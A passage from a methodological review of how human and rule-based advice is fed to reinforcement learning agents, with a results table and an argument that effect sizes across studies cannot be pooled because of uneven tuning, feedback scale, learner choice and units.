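| Yu and colleagues | Pac-Man, Cart Pole | Q-learning | Simulated | Action biasing and control sharing first in Pac-Man, last in Cart Pole with poor advice | — |
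| Yu and colleagues | Pac-Man, Cart Pole | Q-learning | Ten volunteers | Action biasing and control sharing first in Pac-Man; little difference in Cart Pole | — |
| Arakawa and colleagues | Maze, Taxi | DQN | Simulated | Action biasing; reward shaping | — |
| Tholl and colleagues | Cyber defense | PPO | Trained agent | Mask with auxiliary loss; mask with advice in the state; reward shaping with advice in the state | — |
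| Huang and Ontañón | Strategy game, four maps | PPO | Fixed rule | Mask and naive masking; penalty | 0 points on the smallest map, 39 to 39.5 on the others |
| *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Drone | PPO, TD3, DQN | Fixed rule | Replacement ahead of masking, except with TD3 | −0.15 to 0.03 points |
| Stolz and colleagues | Obstacle, two drones, walking robot | PPO | Fixed rule | A mask first in every task | 78.8, 0.02, 0.05 and 1,707 points |

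The table leaves out experiments in which the two routes carried different advice. For example, Wu's figure of 253.80% compares values written by one language model with reward functions produced by other systems. The table also leaves out the robot studies that compared imitation with using takeovers as rewards, because each method received its own corrections.

### Why the leads can't be averaged

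Pooling studies usually means converting each result to a common unit and averaging them, with more weight given to the more precise results. Half the rows can't be pooled because they have no figure to convert. The remaining rows and the rankings have other problems.

One problem is uneven tuning. In 2010, Knox and Stone reported action biasing at the best of several weights, but control sharing with a single fixed schedule. If someone tests four to six equally good weights, the highest measured average will, by chance, be 1.0 to 1.3 standard errors above the true value on average. Reporting the best weight for every method, as Knox and Stone did in 2012, makes the comparison fairer, but the result then applies to a designer who can test many weights first.

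The scale of the feedback is just as arbitrary. In Frogger, Griffith and colleagues counted a "right" label as 100 for action biasing and as 1 for reward shaping, so part of the lead in that row may come from the stronger signal. Using the same number for both wouldn't make them comparable, because adding 100 points to an action value once doesn't influence the agent as much as 100 points of reward earned on every visit.

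Some teachers also give one method more information than another. Yu and colleagues' simulated teacher, for example, gave its full action values only to Q augmentation. These values show how much worse the alternatives are, so an agent using Q augmentation could ignore trivial mistakes and avoid serious ones.

The choice of base learner can change how the methods rank as well as the size of the gap between them. On the drone task in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, masking performed worse than replacement when the learner was PPO or DQN, but slightly better when it was TD3. Studies with human-style feedback rarely use the same learner, so an average over them would depend on which learners were popular.

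The studies also measure performance in different units, so a lead of 27 steps in Mountain Car can't be compared directly with a lead of 0.07 in Pac-Man. The standard remedy is to divide each lead by the spread between runs, but the sources of that spread differ between studies. With a simulated teacher of fixed accuracy, the spread reflects only chance in the learning, the game and the labels. Live trainers add differences between people, so the same lead would look smaller in a study that used them.

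Live studies would also count for very little in a pooled average. Knox and colleagues had ten sessions per condition, compared with Griffith and colleagues' 500 runs. If runs were equally variable, weighting the two studies by number of runs would give ten live sessions about 2% of the weight. All 120 live sessions came from two trainers who also co-wrote the study, so they are weak evidence of how other people would train an agent.

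### Where the boundary falls

Counting wins instead of averaging leads avoids the problem of different units, but the count depends on which methods qualify as agent-agnostic. If control sharing qualifies, the lead of the algorithm-specific methods in Knox and Stone's 2012 experiments disappears. If naive masking qualifies, their lead in the strategy game falls to between 0 and 1.5 points on the three larger maps, and the agent-agnostic methods win by 19.6 points on the smallest.

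Stolz and colleagues' proof allows the ray mask to be placed outside the policy, and counting it as an outside method reverses the result for the walking robot. The algorithm-specific side goes from leading by 1,707 points to trailing by 498, the gap between the ray mask and the best remaining mask.

Pooling within a single study is safer, because the learner, the games and the measure stay the same. Griffith and colleagues' eight conditions are the best candidate. The best algorithm-specific method in each condition, either Advise or action biasing, beats reward shaping, the best agent-agnostic method, by an average of 0.19. That is about a fifth of the distance between the unaided learner and what seems to be the highest possible reward. But nobody could know in advance which of the two would do better in each condition, and Advise was also given the teacher's true accuracy. Action biasing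 alone beats reward shaping by only 0.05.
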